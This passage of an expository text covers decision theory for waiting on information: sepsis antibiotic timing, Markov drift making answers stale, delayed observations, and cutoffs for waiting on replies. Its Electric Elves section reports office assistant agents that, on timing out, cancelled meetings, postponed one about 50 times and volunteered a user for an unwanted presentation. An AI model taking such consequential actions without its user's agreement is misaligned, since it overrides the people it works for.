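Horvitz and Seiver applied the ECDA to accidents with several victims, where paramedics must decide whom to take to hospital first and usually have no trauma surgeon to advise them. Surgeons estimated how the chance of survival falls with delay for each main type of injury. A program calculated the probability of each type from signs that a paramedic can see, and combined these probabilities with the surgeons' estimates.

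In one of their examples, a program diagnoses an unconscious motorcyclist. The most likely diagnosis is severe, permanent brain damage, for which speed usually makes little difference. But the program also gives a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, in which case the patient would benefit from going to hospital immediately. The harm from delay depends mostly on this less likely diagnosis, so a paramedic who considered only the most likely one would underestimate the urgency.

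The same calculation can include uncertain travel times, which depend on the route and the hour of the day. It can also help with a long-standing dispute over whether to treat patients at the scene or drive off at once. Horvitz and Seiver express the benefit of treatment at the scene as the equivalent of reaching hospital sooner. If ten minutes spent slowing a haemorrhage does as much good as arriving 25 minutes sooner, the patient is 15 minutes better off. They illustrated the method on example cases and did not test whether it saved lives.

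Horvitz and Barry used the same quantities at NASA's Mission Control Center in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013, originally from 1995). If a Space Shuttle engine malfunctioned during a burn, flight engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or the shuttle, and stopping too soon could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' screens held far more data than anyone could read in that time.

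Their system, Vista, could order possible faults by how much harm was expected from delay in reviewing them, so a less likely fault could come first if it was more urgent. Horvitz and Barry also worked out when to show an engineer more data, by comparing the best action after reading it, taken later, with the best action without it, taken sooner. If the extra data would not change the engineer's action, showing it can only do harm by delaying that action. The dispatcher faces the same problem, but here the delay is a matter of seconds and comes from reading information the computer already has.

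### Treating an infection before the laboratory result

Sepsis is a good test of these ideas because researchers have tried to measure the harm done by each hour of delay. Laboratories can take up to three days to confirm an infection and identify which drugs work against it, according to *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections*. Treating before then means giving antibiotics to some people who do not need them. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the guideline that sets the one-hour and three-hour limits, reports that about 10 to 30% of patients initially treated for sepsis turn out to have no bacterial infection. Unneeded antibiotics can damage the kidneys or lead to a dangerous gut infection, and they promote resistance, which harms other patients later.

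The best-known estimate of the harm from delayed treatment comes from a 2006 study of 2,154 patients with septic shock by Kumar and colleagues. Survival fell by an average of 7.6% for every hour without antimicrobial treatment, according to *Sepsis Stewardship*. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, by Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, found a much smaller effect in 35,000 patients who received antibiotics within six hours of arriving at Californian emergency departments. Each hour of delay was associated with mortality 1.8 percentage points higher among patients in shock (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.0) and 0.3 points higher among those with the mildest sepsis (0.01 to 0.6). Liu and colleagues note that Kumar's patients came from an earlier era of care and waited a median of six hours for treatment, and that more than half of them died.

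Even the direction of the effect depends on statistical adjustment. In Liu and colleagues' data, patients who received antibiotics in the first hour died more often than those treated in the second (11.4% against 9.5%), because doctors treat the sickest people first. Delay appears harmful only after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But in a Japanese study, *Implementation of earlier antibiotic administration in patients with severe sepsis*, mortality was still higher for treatment in the first hour than in the second after adjustment (28.7% against 21.6%), which may not have fully accounted for severity. In other hospitals, late antibiotics may reflect poor care in general, which would make delay look more harmful than it is.

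*Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* (2023) shows how much estimates of the link between antibiotic delay and mortality vary with the method of analysis. In its hour-by-hour model, every hour of delay was associated with more deaths among patients with septic shock, but among patients without shock, only delays of more than six hours were associated with more deaths.

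Randomized trials would avoid the problem, but there are few of them. Prescott and colleagues describe one with 872 patients in which a one-hour treatment protocol brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The estimated effect on deaths ranged from a 52% reduction to a 39% increase. EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk* reports a later analysis of the same patients, which found higher mortality among those who waited more than an hour. But the analysis compared patients by when they received the drugs rather than by their assigned group, so it lost the protection of randomization. Prescott and colleagues doubt that trials large enough to settle the matter are feasible or ethical.

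A rough calculation shows how far these figures can still guide the decision. Let q be the probability that the patient does not need antibiotics, h the harm of an unneeded course, and c the harm of each hour's delay to a patient who does need them. Treating now has an expected loss of q × h. Waiting d hours for a perfect answer has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c × d. Waiting is therefore better only if

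h > c × d × (1 − q) / q

If c is 1.8 points and q is 20% for a patient in shock, waiting an hour is justified only if an unneeded course of antibiotics kills more than seven patients in 100. Even with the values in these ranges that most favour waiting, 0.8 points and 30%, it would have to kill almost two in 100. The true figure is probably well below that, so doctors should treat shock at once, despite the weak evidence on exactly how much harm an hour's delay does.

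The decision is harder in milder cases. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used two prediction models to sort about 34,000 emergency patients by their risk of sepsis and of shock. At the main site, about three quarters of the patients with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock received antibiotics, but only 14.7% of the group turned out to have sepsis. The study found no clear increase in deaths when these patients waited more than three hours for antibiotics.

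If the other 85% did not need the drugs, and each hour of delay raises mortality among those with sepsis by 0.3 percentage points, a three-hour wait is justified when an unneeded course kills more than about 1.6 patients in 1,000. But given Liu and colleagues' confidence interval, that threshold could be anywhere from 0.05 to 3.1 in 1,000. The right choice depends on how harmful unneeded antibiotics are and how much weight to give to future resistance. Waiting three hours is also less useful than it would be if it gave a perfect answer, because examination and quick tests can be wrong.

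Sorting patients more finely could narrow the range. According to HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026), Rhee and colleagues reported in August 2026 that a standard early-warning score can identify patients with suspected sepsis for whom delay is associated with more deaths. Protos adjusted its decay rates to a patient's vital signs for the same reason.

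### Rough estimates of the cost

Few people facing a delay have 35,000 earlier cases to learn from. The curves in Protos came from one physician's judgment, and Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes to them could alter how long the program computed and sometimes which treatment it recommended. This is a serious objection to any method that needs an exact measure of the harm from each minute of delay.

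A rough range for the loss from delay is often enough to decide whether to wait. Suppose the dispatcher knows only that each hour's delay loses between 1 and 4. Waiting is right if the answer will come within 6 hours and wrong if it will take more than 24, so a better estimate would help only for delays in between. Protos treated uncertain probabilities in the same way, and could stop computing once the whole range lay on one side of the threshold. Horvitz and Barry suggest an even simpler rule for displays, that of showing extra data whenever it could change the best action, with at most a crude allowance for how critical the situation is.

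When the loss grows steadily, a moderate error in estimating it does harm only in close cases, just like an error in estimating an answer's value. A dispatcher who estimates the hourly loss at 3 when it is really 2 will wait at most 8 hours for an answer worth 24, when the correct limit is 12. This error loses the dispatcher at most 8 units of value.

Timing errors matter more when there is a deadline. A dispatcher who thinks the crew leaves in six hours, but is wrong because it leaves in five, may wait five and a half hours for an answer and end up with nothing instead of an expected 76. When the deadline is uncertain, it is safer to estimate the chance of missing it than to plan around the most likely time. The dispatcher only needs to know whether that chance is above or below 24%, so an estimate of "probably less than one in ten" is precise enough.

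## When the answer describes a situation that has changed

So far, the manager's answer has still been true when the dispatcher acted on it, because the greater need stayed in one district. With drift, the need can move while the dispatcher waits for the answer.

### The chance that an answer still holds

A Markov chain is a model of something that moves at random among a fixed set of states. Its next move depends only on its current state, not on how long it has been there or where it was before. The dispatcher's chain has two states, greater need in the north and greater need in the south, and it leaves either one at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance that the greater need moves from one to the other in any given minute is about 1 in 600.

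Let s(t) be the chance that, t hours after the question, the need is in the same district as when the dispatcher asked. Over a further short time h, the need leaves that district with probability 0.1h if it is there, and comes back with probability 0.1h if it is not. So

s(t + h) = s(t) × (1 − 0.1h) + [1 − s(t)] × 0.1h

Subtracting s(t) from both sides and dividing by h gives the rate at which s changes:

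rate of change of s = 0.1 − 0.2 × s(t) = −0.2 × [s(t) − 0.5]

The gap between s and 0.5 therefore shrinks at a constant proportional rate of 0.2 per hour. It starts at 0.5, because the answer is certainly true at the moment it describes. After d hours,

s(d) = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.2d)

A stale answer describes the situation at the time the dispatcher asked. It is still right 91% of the time after one hour, 77% after three and 57% after ten. In 37% of cases, the need has not moved at all during the ten hours. In the other 20 percentage points of the 57%, it has moved away and come back. As the delay grows, the chance that the answer is still right approaches 50%, because the chain's long-run distribution has it spending half its time in each state.

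*Information Latency* (Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) gives the formula for any chain with two states. If r is the long-run share of time in the reported state and λ is the sum of the two rates of leaving, the report still holds after d hours with probability r + (1 − r)e^(−λd). One answer can therefore stay reliable much longer than the other. Suppose the need moves from north to south at a rate of 0.05 per hour and from south to north at 0.2, so that it spends 80% of its time in the north. The probability that a report of "north" still holds never falls below 80%. For a report of "south", the probability falls below 50% after 3.9 hours, and from then on a dispatcher who was told "south" should send the crew north.

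Subedi and Shrestha describe the same pattern for a lender who sees that a borrower has fallen behind on payments, a fairly rare event. Soon afterwards, the borrower is probably still in trouble. Later it is hard to say, and later still the borrower has probably recovered, as most do. So uncertainty can rise and then fall as a rare observation ages. Even so, averaged over everything a report might contain, a newer report is always at least as useful as an older one to someone deciding alone.

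### How long to wait for a stale answer

A dispatcher who follows a stale answer earns 100 if it still holds and 20 if it doesn't. Before the hourly loss, the expected utility is

20 + 80 × s(d) = 60 + 40e^(−0.2d)

Acting at once is worth 76, so without the hourly loss, the dispatcher should wait only if the answer will come within 4.6 hours. With the loss of 2 an hour, the limit is about 3 hours, compared with 12 when there was no drift.

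The dispatcher's own judgment also goes out of date. Being 70% confident in north now justifies only 61% confidence after three hours of drift. A dispatcher who waits d hours and hears nothing can expect 60 + 16e^(−0.2d), less the hourly loss. In the terms of the previous section, a stale answer that arrives after three hours has a value of information of 13.2, down from 24, and the expected cost of delayed action is also 13.2. The hourly loss accounts for 6 of that cost, and the dispatcher's outdated judgment accounts for the rest.

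A fresh answer describes the situation as it is when the manager replies. If the crew leaves as soon as the reply comes, it goes to the right district, and waiting is worth 100 − 2d. The limit is then 12 hours, the same as without drift.

| Delay in hours | Chance that a stale answer still holds | Expected utility with a stale answer | With a fresh answer | With no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90.7 | 98 | 71.1 |
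| 3 | 77% | 76.0 | 94 | 62.8 |
| 6 | 65% | 60.0 | 88 | 52.8 |
| 12 | 55% | 39.6 | 76 | 37.5 |

The utilities in the table include the hourly loss. At six hours, the dispatcher should wait for a fresh answer but not for a stale one, even though both may be the same word. If the manager checked the districts when the question came in and then went into a meeting, the answer "north" describes the districts as they were six hours earlier. Checking again before replying would be worth 28 to the dispatcher, more than a perfect and immediate answer was worth in the case without drift.

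Many answers fall between these two cases. If the manager's last look at the districts was a hours before the crew leaves, and the whole delay is d hours, waiting is worth

60 + 40e^(−0.2a) − 2d

If the reply is based on information that is one hour old, the dispatcher can wait up to 8.4 hours for it. To plan how long to wait, a dispatcher therefore needs to know both when the reply will come and how recent its information will be. People who promise a reply "by four o'clock" usually don't say how recent the information will be.

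Paying for a faster answer can also be worthwhile. Becherer, Reisinger and Tam (2026), in *Mean-field games of speedy information access with observation costs*, model people who can pay more for a shorter delay, as with medical tests that come back faster for a larger fee. This dispatcher should pay up to 14.8 to get a stale answer after one hour instead of three. Only 4 of that is the hourly loss, and the other 10.8 is the value the answer would have lost to drift.

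### A current wish and an old description

A reply can reflect what someone wants now but rely on facts that are out of date. An assistant tells a traveller at noon that the early flight costs £180 and the late one £120. At six the traveller replies, "The late one," because they would rather save £60 than arrive early. They are relying on the noon fares, and the late flight now costs £190. If the assistant books it at that price, even a minute after the reply, the traveller will probably get something they don't want.

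The dispatcher's manager may be in the same position. Suppose the manager cannot see the districts and relies on the water levels in the dispatcher's message. If the message goes unread for four hours and the manager then answers within a minute, the answer is based on four-hour-old levels and has a 72% chance of still being right. Measuring how quickly the manager works would not reveal the problem. *Decision Age* (2026), a paper on military command systems that combine several sensors, similarly argues that a system can keep every link within its permitted delay and still make decisions that are chronically out of date.

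Someone who sends a description with a question can reduce the problem by linking to the live figures instead of copying them, or by timestamping the copy so the respondent can see how old it is. If neither is possible, the asker can compare the description with the current situation when the reply arrives. If nothing relevant has changed, the reply is as good as a fresh one.

### When more observation comes with a worse result

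The examples so far involve one question and one answer. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study someone who gets new information every period while the state keeps changing. In one example, a naval unit tracks a submarine that moves every day. Each day the unit searches one sector and learns only whether the submarine is there. On the last day, day n, it predicts which sector the submarine is in, and only that prediction counts.

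In general, the state follows a Markov chain with k states. In each period the decision maker names one state and hears "yes" or "no". The payoff depends on the last choice and the true state at that time. Shaiderman and Solan write v(n) for the highest expected payoff in a problem with n periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ask whether v(n) grows with n, since a longer problem allows more observations.

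If the chain starts in its long-run distribution, adding a day never lowers the value of the problem. Someone with an extra day can ignore what they observe on it. The probabilities on the next day are the same as at the start, because a further step leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. The person then faces exactly the shorter problem, so the longer one is worth at least as much.

The gains also shrink quickly. Shaiderman and Solan prove that v(n) is within (1 − 1/k)^(n−1) of its limit. To show this, they consider a decision maker who names a state at random each day. Whatever the true probabilities, each guess has a 1/k chance of being right. One correct guess reveals the state exactly, and from then on the decision maker can expect to do at least as well as the limit. The only loss comes from the chance of never guessing right, which is (1 − 1/k)^(n−1) after n − 1 days. With ten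 sectors, 22 days of searching are enough to get within 0.1 of the best achievable result.

Sometimes the gains from further observations stop. With two states, one observation reveals the current state, so earlier observations add nothing. In one chain with four states, the chance of a correct prediction rises from 0.489 after one observation to 0.500 after two, and further observations do not improve it. In another chain, however, the gains never stop. A target moves at random around a circle of four places, one step to either side each day. The searcher's chance of success keeps rising towards a half but never reaches it, because there is always some chance that every search so far has missed.

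The result is different if the decision maker already knows something about the present. In Shaiderman and Solan's two-state example, the chain stays in state 1 with probability 2/3 and moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 1/2. In the long run it spends 60% of its time in state 1, but the decision maker initially gives that state a probability of 2/3. Predicting at once succeeds with probability 0.667. Waiting for one observation and predicting on the second day lowers this to 0.611, and waiting for two and predicting on the third day lowers it to 0.602. With longer waits, it keeps falling towards 0.6.

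This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information cannot lower expected utility, because the theorem compares choosing with and without an answer at the same time, while each extra round here also moves the prediction one day later. In this example the observations are worthless. After seeing state 1, the decision maker should predict state 1 for the next day, and after seeing state 2, both predictions are equally good. Always predicting state 1 is therefore as good as any other plan. Someone who had to predict on the third day without looking would also succeed with probability 0.602, so the whole fall comes from having to predict a later day.

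*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) separates the two effects in a more general model, with one term for what the new information adds and another for the loss from acting later. These terms correspond to the value of information and the expected cost of delayed action in the previous section.

The starting point matters for the dispatcher too. A dispatcher who starts at 50/50, the long-run distribution, can expect 60 from acting alone at any time, so drift does not make their own judgment worse. Without an hourly loss, they should wait for an answer however long it takes, because even a very old one is slightly better than a coin toss. With a loss of 2 an hour, they can wait about 6 hours. The dispatcher who is 70% sure can wait only 3, because their knowledge goes out of date while they wait. A recent tip is therefore a reason to act soon, even if the situation is not otherwise urgent.

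Shaiderman and Solan also consider someone who has just seen the true state. Averaged over the long-run distribution of states, delaying the decision further never raises that person's expected payoff, even with a new observation every day. A dispatcher who has just had a reliable report and can send the crew therefore gains nothing, on average, by waiting for another.

### Deciding on delayed observations

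The dispatcher's wait has not affected either district, but askers often do things during the delay that change the situation the answer is about. For example, the dispatcher might send a pump to the south while the question is pending, and then hear from the manager that the south needs the crew more. The manager would have been right at the time, but the pump may since have reduced the need.

Researchers in control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time, have worked on delayed observations since at least the 1970s. Their standard solution is to choose each action based on the last known state and every action taken since. *Blind Decision Making* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2020) describes this approach and its limits. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the controller can start from the last known state, work forward one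 action at a time, and calculate how likely each possible current state is. The controller can ignore anything that happened before the last known state.

The dispatcher should keep a record of what has been done since the question went out, and read the answer alongside it. Someone who reads only the answer may respond to the same problem twice. People make this mistake with a slow shower when they turn the tap further before the first turn has warmed the water, and then scald themselves.

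The same method covers actions that take effect late. Choosing an order now that someone will carry out in three hours requires the same forecast as acting immediately on a three-hour-old report. If the payoff depended on where the need was when the crew arrived, an hour's drive would effectively make every answer an hour older.

The method is exact but can need a lot of computing. With five possible actions and a delay of four steps, it has to consider 625 sequences of actions for each last known state. Agarwal and Aggarwal mention the shortcut of treating the most likely current state as the true one. This works when one state is much more likely than the others, but it ignores unlikely states in which the same action would do great harm. Their own algorithm picks the action with the best average result over all the possible current states, as the expected-utility rule requires. It still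 simplifies the problem by assuming that the true state will be known from the next step on.

Ignoring the delay is worse. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) reports that methods that use only the last observation, and not the actions taken since, deteriorate quickly as the delay grows. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, do not compensate for delayed observations.

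### Losses from delay, proved and measured

Even the best use of an old observation leaves some loss when the situation has changed in ways nobody could have predicted. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, compared the best possible policy under delay with the best policy without it. If every action has a certain outcome, the delay causes no loss, because the controller can work out the current state exactly.

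They also measured the loss in a simulation with a row of 20 positions. Over ten steps, an agent earned one point for each step it spent in either of the two middle positions. Its moves went as intended 99% of the time in one version and 80% of the time in the other.

| Delay in steps | Points lost when moves were 99% reliable | Points lost when moves were 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
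| 2 | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 0.328 |

A delay of one step caused almost no loss. Most of the loss came with the second and third steps, and the fourth added very little. The dispatcher's losses from drift also level off, but they rise fastest at the start. At longer delays, the less predictable version lost about 50% more than the other.

Chen and colleagues prove that the loss can also appear all at once. For any length of delay, they construct a problem in which that delay does no harm but one more step of delay lowers the expected reward by about 0.5 out of a possible 1. The effect, which they call mysterious, is another form of deadline. The controller can earn a reward at only one moment, and the right action then depends on an earlier state. With the shorter delay, the controller learns that state just in time to act on it, but with the longer one it has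 to guess.

### The age of information and its value

Engineers who design sensor networks often measure the age of information, a metric that dates from 2012. It is the time since the most recent update received was generated. If an update was 10 minutes old when it arrived 5 minutes ago, its age is now 15 minutes. Age is easy to track because it requires only time stamps, but it does not reflect how fast the facts change.

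In *A Framework for Characterising the Value of Information in Hidden Markov Models*, Wang, Badiu and Coon (2021) point out that an old temperature reading may still be good enough to act on, while even a recent report of a moving device's position may be nearly useless. They propose measuring how much the observations received so far reduce uncertainty about the present state. For the process they study, this quantity falls at a rate set by the process. They call it the value of information, but it is closer to the information gain described earlier because it does not depend on the decision being made.

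The age of a report is therefore only one input to the decision. The dispatcher must combine it with the rate of drift to forecast where the need is now, then use the payoffs to choose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) uses age this way, to turn the last observation into a forecast of the current state. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) adds that an update is of little use if nothing has changed since the last one, or if it arrives when the system cannot act on it. A manager who reports every ten minutes while the only crew is out on a job keeps the age low without helping the dispatcher.

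The average time between reports can be misleading too. Subedi and Shrestha compare two sources that each send an update every 30 days on average. If the updates come exactly 30 days apart, the latest one is on average 15 days old when somebody needs it. If they come at random at a constant rate, it is on average 30 days old, because a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If a dispatcher relies on a notice board that the manager updates every six hours on average, the latest notice is right 79% of the time when the updates are regular and 73% when they come at random.

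A recent but incomplete report can be better than a complete old one. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, work out when this happens for someone estimating the average of two independent signals. They measure delay in coherence times. One coherence time is how long it takes an old reading's usefulness as a forecast to fall to 37% of its original level, which for the dispatcher is five hours. A current reading from one sensor is better than readings from both once those are more than about 0.35 coherence times old. Similarly, if a driver in the area can immediately name the district that needs the crew with 80% accuracy, the driver's answer is better than a perfect report from the manager that is more than two and a half hours old, though an asker who has both should use both.

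### Asking for a rule

Parts of an answer can go out of date at different speeds. Moeller and Krishnamachari imagine two servers whose total workload changes slowly while the difference between their workloads changes quickly. An old report is useful for estimating the total long after it stops helping to decide which server should get the next job. Someone who expects a slow reply should therefore ask about whatever changes slowly, and find out the rest when it is time to act.

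Suppose the greater need moves between the districts because the river rises and falls. The dispatcher can read the river gauge at any time but doesn't know what the level means for each district. The dispatcher can ask for a rule, such as "North if the river is above two metres, otherwise south", instead of asking "Which district needs the crew more?" A correct rule is as good as a fresh answer, because the dispatcher reads the gauge just before sending the crew. The need may move several times before the reply comes, but the dispatcher can now wait up to 12 hours for it instead of 3.

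The rule loses some of this advantage if the river level is an imperfect guide. If the rule picks the right district 85% of the time, it is worth 88 before subtracting the hourly loss, however long the reply takes. A plain answer is worth more than that only if it comes within about 1.8 hours. The dispatcher can wait up to 6 hours for such a rule, still twice as long as for a plain answer. So it is better to ask a plain question if the manager is likely to reply quickly, and to ask for a rule otherwise.

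The traveller's assistant can do the same by asking how much cheaper the late flight would have to be. An answer such as "Take the late one if it saves at least £50" still applies after the fares have changed, provided that the traveller's preferences change less than the fares do. Medical guidelines also consist largely of such rules. The sepsis guideline described earlier lets a doctor act on a patient's present condition without waiting for an expert to review the case.

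Rules also require more of both people. The manager has to think about situations that may never arise. The dispatcher has to be able to observe the condition when acting, so a rule about the river doesn't help a dispatcher who has no river gauge.

The rule can also go out of date. For example, engineers may put up a temporary flood barrier in the north. Once it is up, the north stays dry and the south needs the crew more at any river level, so the rule sends the crew to the wrong district whenever the river is high. If the river is high half the time, the outdated rule is right half the time, no better than a very old plain answer.

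If the barrier goes up at a rate of 0.02 per hour (after 50 hours on average), independently of the river level, waiting d hours for the rule is worth 60 + 40e^(−0.02d) − 2d. The limit on waiting then falls from 12 hours to about 8.8. This is still nearly three times the limit for a plain answer in the original example, because the rule lasts much longer than the facts it refers to. The rule would lose its whole advantage over a plain answer only if it lasted five hours or less on average.

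But the calculation overestimates how well the rule works if the barrier and the river are connected, and they probably are. Engineers put up flood barriers when the water is high, which is when the dispatcher's rule is to send the crew north. The dispatcher may then read an accurate gauge, apply the rule correctly and still send the crew to the wrong district nearly every time the river rises. The fresh reading may even make the dispatcher more confident than an old plain answer would. The traveller's rule can fail in the same way. If a meeting moves to the morning, £50 no longer makes up for arriving late, and the assistant can't learn that from the fares.

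An outdated rule is easier to recognise if it came with a reason. If the manager writes "North if the river is above two metres, because the embankment there is low", a dispatcher who hears about the barrier can see that the reason no longer applies and ask again. A dispatcher given only the rule might not realise that the barrier affects the decision.

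## How long to wait for someone who may not reply

So far in this example, the dispatcher has known when the manager's answer would arrive. Most people who send a question know only roughly how long replies tend to take, and some questions are never answered. The asker then needs a cutoff for waiting, or a good reason not to set one.

A research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, the office assistants described earlier. Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, which tracked its user's calendar, location and computer activity. Friday's hardest regular task was to tell the other people at a meeting whether its user would be there on time. Friday often couldn't determine this without asking the user, who usually knew, but everyone else could be sitting in the meeting room while it waited for a reply.

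### Two rules that failed

The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should handle such cases alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching rules), one to choose an action and one to decide whether to ask. When the second tree led it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. Some users were away and did not answer, so their colleagues wasted time waiting for news.

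The developers then gave Friday a cutoff of five minutes, after which it followed the first tree. Scerri and colleagues report that this helped, but that it led to some dramatic failures once the assistants ran around the clock:

- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the cutoff forced it to choose alone.
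- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The cutoff was directly involved in the second and fourth failures. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) explains that the assistant in the fourth case did ask its user first, but he did not answer in time, and it then followed a rule it had learned wrongly from a few examples. A longer wait would have given him more chance to refuse, but it would not have corrected the rule.

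The effect of a five-minute cutoff also depended on the question. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their desks, an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies come at a constant rate, 63% of the desk answers would arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% of the handheld answers and 0.2% of the answers about presentations.

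The assistant made a different mistake with the meeting it moved 50 times. Each postponement followed a learned rule and caused little trouble alone, but together they delayed the meeting by about four hours and generated many messages. The assistant needed to compare whole plans, such as one long postponement against many short ones.

### A model of asking with a cutoff

Scerri and colleagues built a model to make that comparison. It has four parts:

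- the expected quality of a decision, which depends on who makes it and may change with time;
- the probability that the other person replies at each moment;
- the wait cost, which grows until a deadline and then stays level;
- postponement, which moves the deadline back for a price.

Let Q_H(t) be the expected utility, before wait costs, of a decision that the human makes at time t, and Q_A(t) the same for the asker deciding alone. W(t) is the wait cost up to time t, f(t) is the probability density of a reply at that time, and S(t) is the chance that no reply has come by then. Leaving postponement aside, the expected utilities of acting now, waiting without limit, and waiting until T and then acting are

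EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T f(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The integrals average over all possible reply times. The last term covers the case where no reply has come by the cutoff.

Suppose the dispatcher's manager replies at a constant rate of 0.25 per hour, so that a reply takes four hours on average. Suppose also, for now, that the greater need stays in one district and that each hour of delay still loses 2. Acting now is worth 76, and waiting without limit is worth 100 − 2 × 4 = 92. Waiting up to four hours is worth 86.1, because there is a 37% chance that the dispatcher gives up before the reply arrives. In this case any cutoff lowers the value of waiting, and an earlier cutoff lowers it more.

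### When to stop waiting

Scerri and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can find the best moment to take a decision back by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. For a single question with a cutoff, this gives a simple rule. The reply rate, r(t) = f(t) / S(t), is the chance per hour that a reply arrives, given that none has arrived yet. The asker should go on waiting while

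r(t) × [Q_H(t) − Q_A(t)] > W′(t) − Q_A′(t)

The left side is the reply rate times the gain from a reply. On the right, W′(t) is the hourly wait cost, and −Q_A′(t) is how much value the asker's own judgment loses each hour. The rule does not include what the asker has already lost by waiting.

With the greater need fixed, the dispatcher's left side is 0.25 × 24 = 6 and the right side is 2. Neither changes with time, so waiting for a while and then giving up is never the best choice. If the dispatcher was right to start waiting, it is still right to wait after ten hours of silence. If the average reply took more than 12 hours, the left side would be below 2 from the start and the dispatcher should not wait at all.

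This agrees with the first of three lemmas in the 2002 paper. An asker should plan to take the decision back if, at some moment, the expected harm from leaving it with the other person exceeds the difference in quality between that person's decision and the asker's own. At each moment, the asker should use the reply probabilities given the silence so far. Scerri and colleagues conclude that if the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the reply rate is constant, someone who has handed over a decision should leave it there indefinitely. The expected harm from waiting further is the same at every moment, though the total may turn out to be high.

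A cutoff makes sense again if the loss from waiting accelerates. Suppose the dispatcher's hourly loss starts at zero and rises by 1 each hour. The right side of the rule is then t, and the dispatcher should stop waiting after six hours. Meetings are probably closer to this case, since people lose patience faster after twenty minutes in a room than after two.

### A cutoff for stale answers

The conclusion about waiting indefinitely also depends on a third condition, that the value of each person's decision stays the same over time. Scerri and colleagues assume this in their worked example, but note that it suits static facts and preferences and will not always be accurate in a changing environment. They do not calculate what happens when it fails. The following calculation, which is not theirs, applies their formulas to the dispatcher with drift.

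The greater need again moves between the districts at a rate of 0.1 per hour in each direction, and the manager's answer is stale. As before, an answer that arrives after t hours is worth 60 + 40e^(−0.2t) before the hourly loss, and the dispatcher's own judgment is by then worth 60 + 16e^(−0.2t). The manager still replies at a constant 0.25 per hour, so waiting without limit is worth

60 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.45 − 2 × 4 = 74.2

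This is less than the 76 from acting now. But the dispatcher has a better plan than either. The gain from a reply is 24e^(−0.2t), and the dispatcher's own judgment loses 3.2e^(−0.2t) per hour, so the rule is to go on waiting while

6e^(−0.2t) > 2 + 3.2e^(−0.2t)

At the start the left side is 6 and the right side is 5.2, so the dispatcher should ask and wait. The two sides are equal after 1.7 hours. With that cutoff the expected utility is

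74.2 − 6.2e^(−0.45 × 1.7) + 8e^(−0.25 × 1.7) = 76.6

The best plan has a cutoff even though the reply rate is constant and the loss from waiting grows steadily. This is because a reply is worth less the later it comes, while the hourly loss stays the same. However high the reply rate is, the chance of a reply in the next hour is eventually worth less than the hourly loss of 2.

The lemma still holds, because its condition lets the quality of decisions change with time. In this example, the expected loss from further waiting is always 8, and the difference in quality falls below 8 after about 5.5 hours. The lemma therefore correctly implies that the dispatcher should take the decision back at some point, but it does not determine when. A cutoff of 5.5 hours is worth 75.7, which is better than waiting without limit but worse than acting at once.

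The improvement from 76 to 76.6 is small, and the exact cutoff matters little. Any cutoff up to about four and a half hours is at least as good as acting immediately. Waiting helps because the reply may come early. If the dispatcher knew that the answer would take exactly four hours, waiting would be worth only 70. When four hours is just the average, there is a 34% chance of a reply within the first 1.7 hours, and the dispatcher can benefit from early replies without waiting for late ones.

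| Average reply time | Best cutoff for a stale answer | Expected utility with that cutoff | Expected utility without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.7 hours | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| 2 hours | 7.4 hours | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| 3 hours | 4.4 hours | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| 4 hours | 1.7 hours | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| 5 hours | act at once | 76.0 | 70.0 |

The cutoff for waiting matters most when respondents are slow enough that waiting is a close decision. For quick respondents, the cutoff is long and makes almost no difference, because they nearly always reply before it.

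If the manager looks at the districts again before replying, the dispatcher should wait without limit, which is worth 92, the same as without drift. Waiting becomes more worthwhile over time, because the manager's answer keeps its full value while the dispatcher's own judgment gets worse. The gain from a reply rises from 24 towards 40, and the expected benefit of waiting another hour rises from 6 towards 10. A dispatcher who doesn't know whether the manager will look again therefore doesn't know whether to set a cutoff, but can resolve this by adding a line to the question asking the manager to check before replying.

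### When silence is informative

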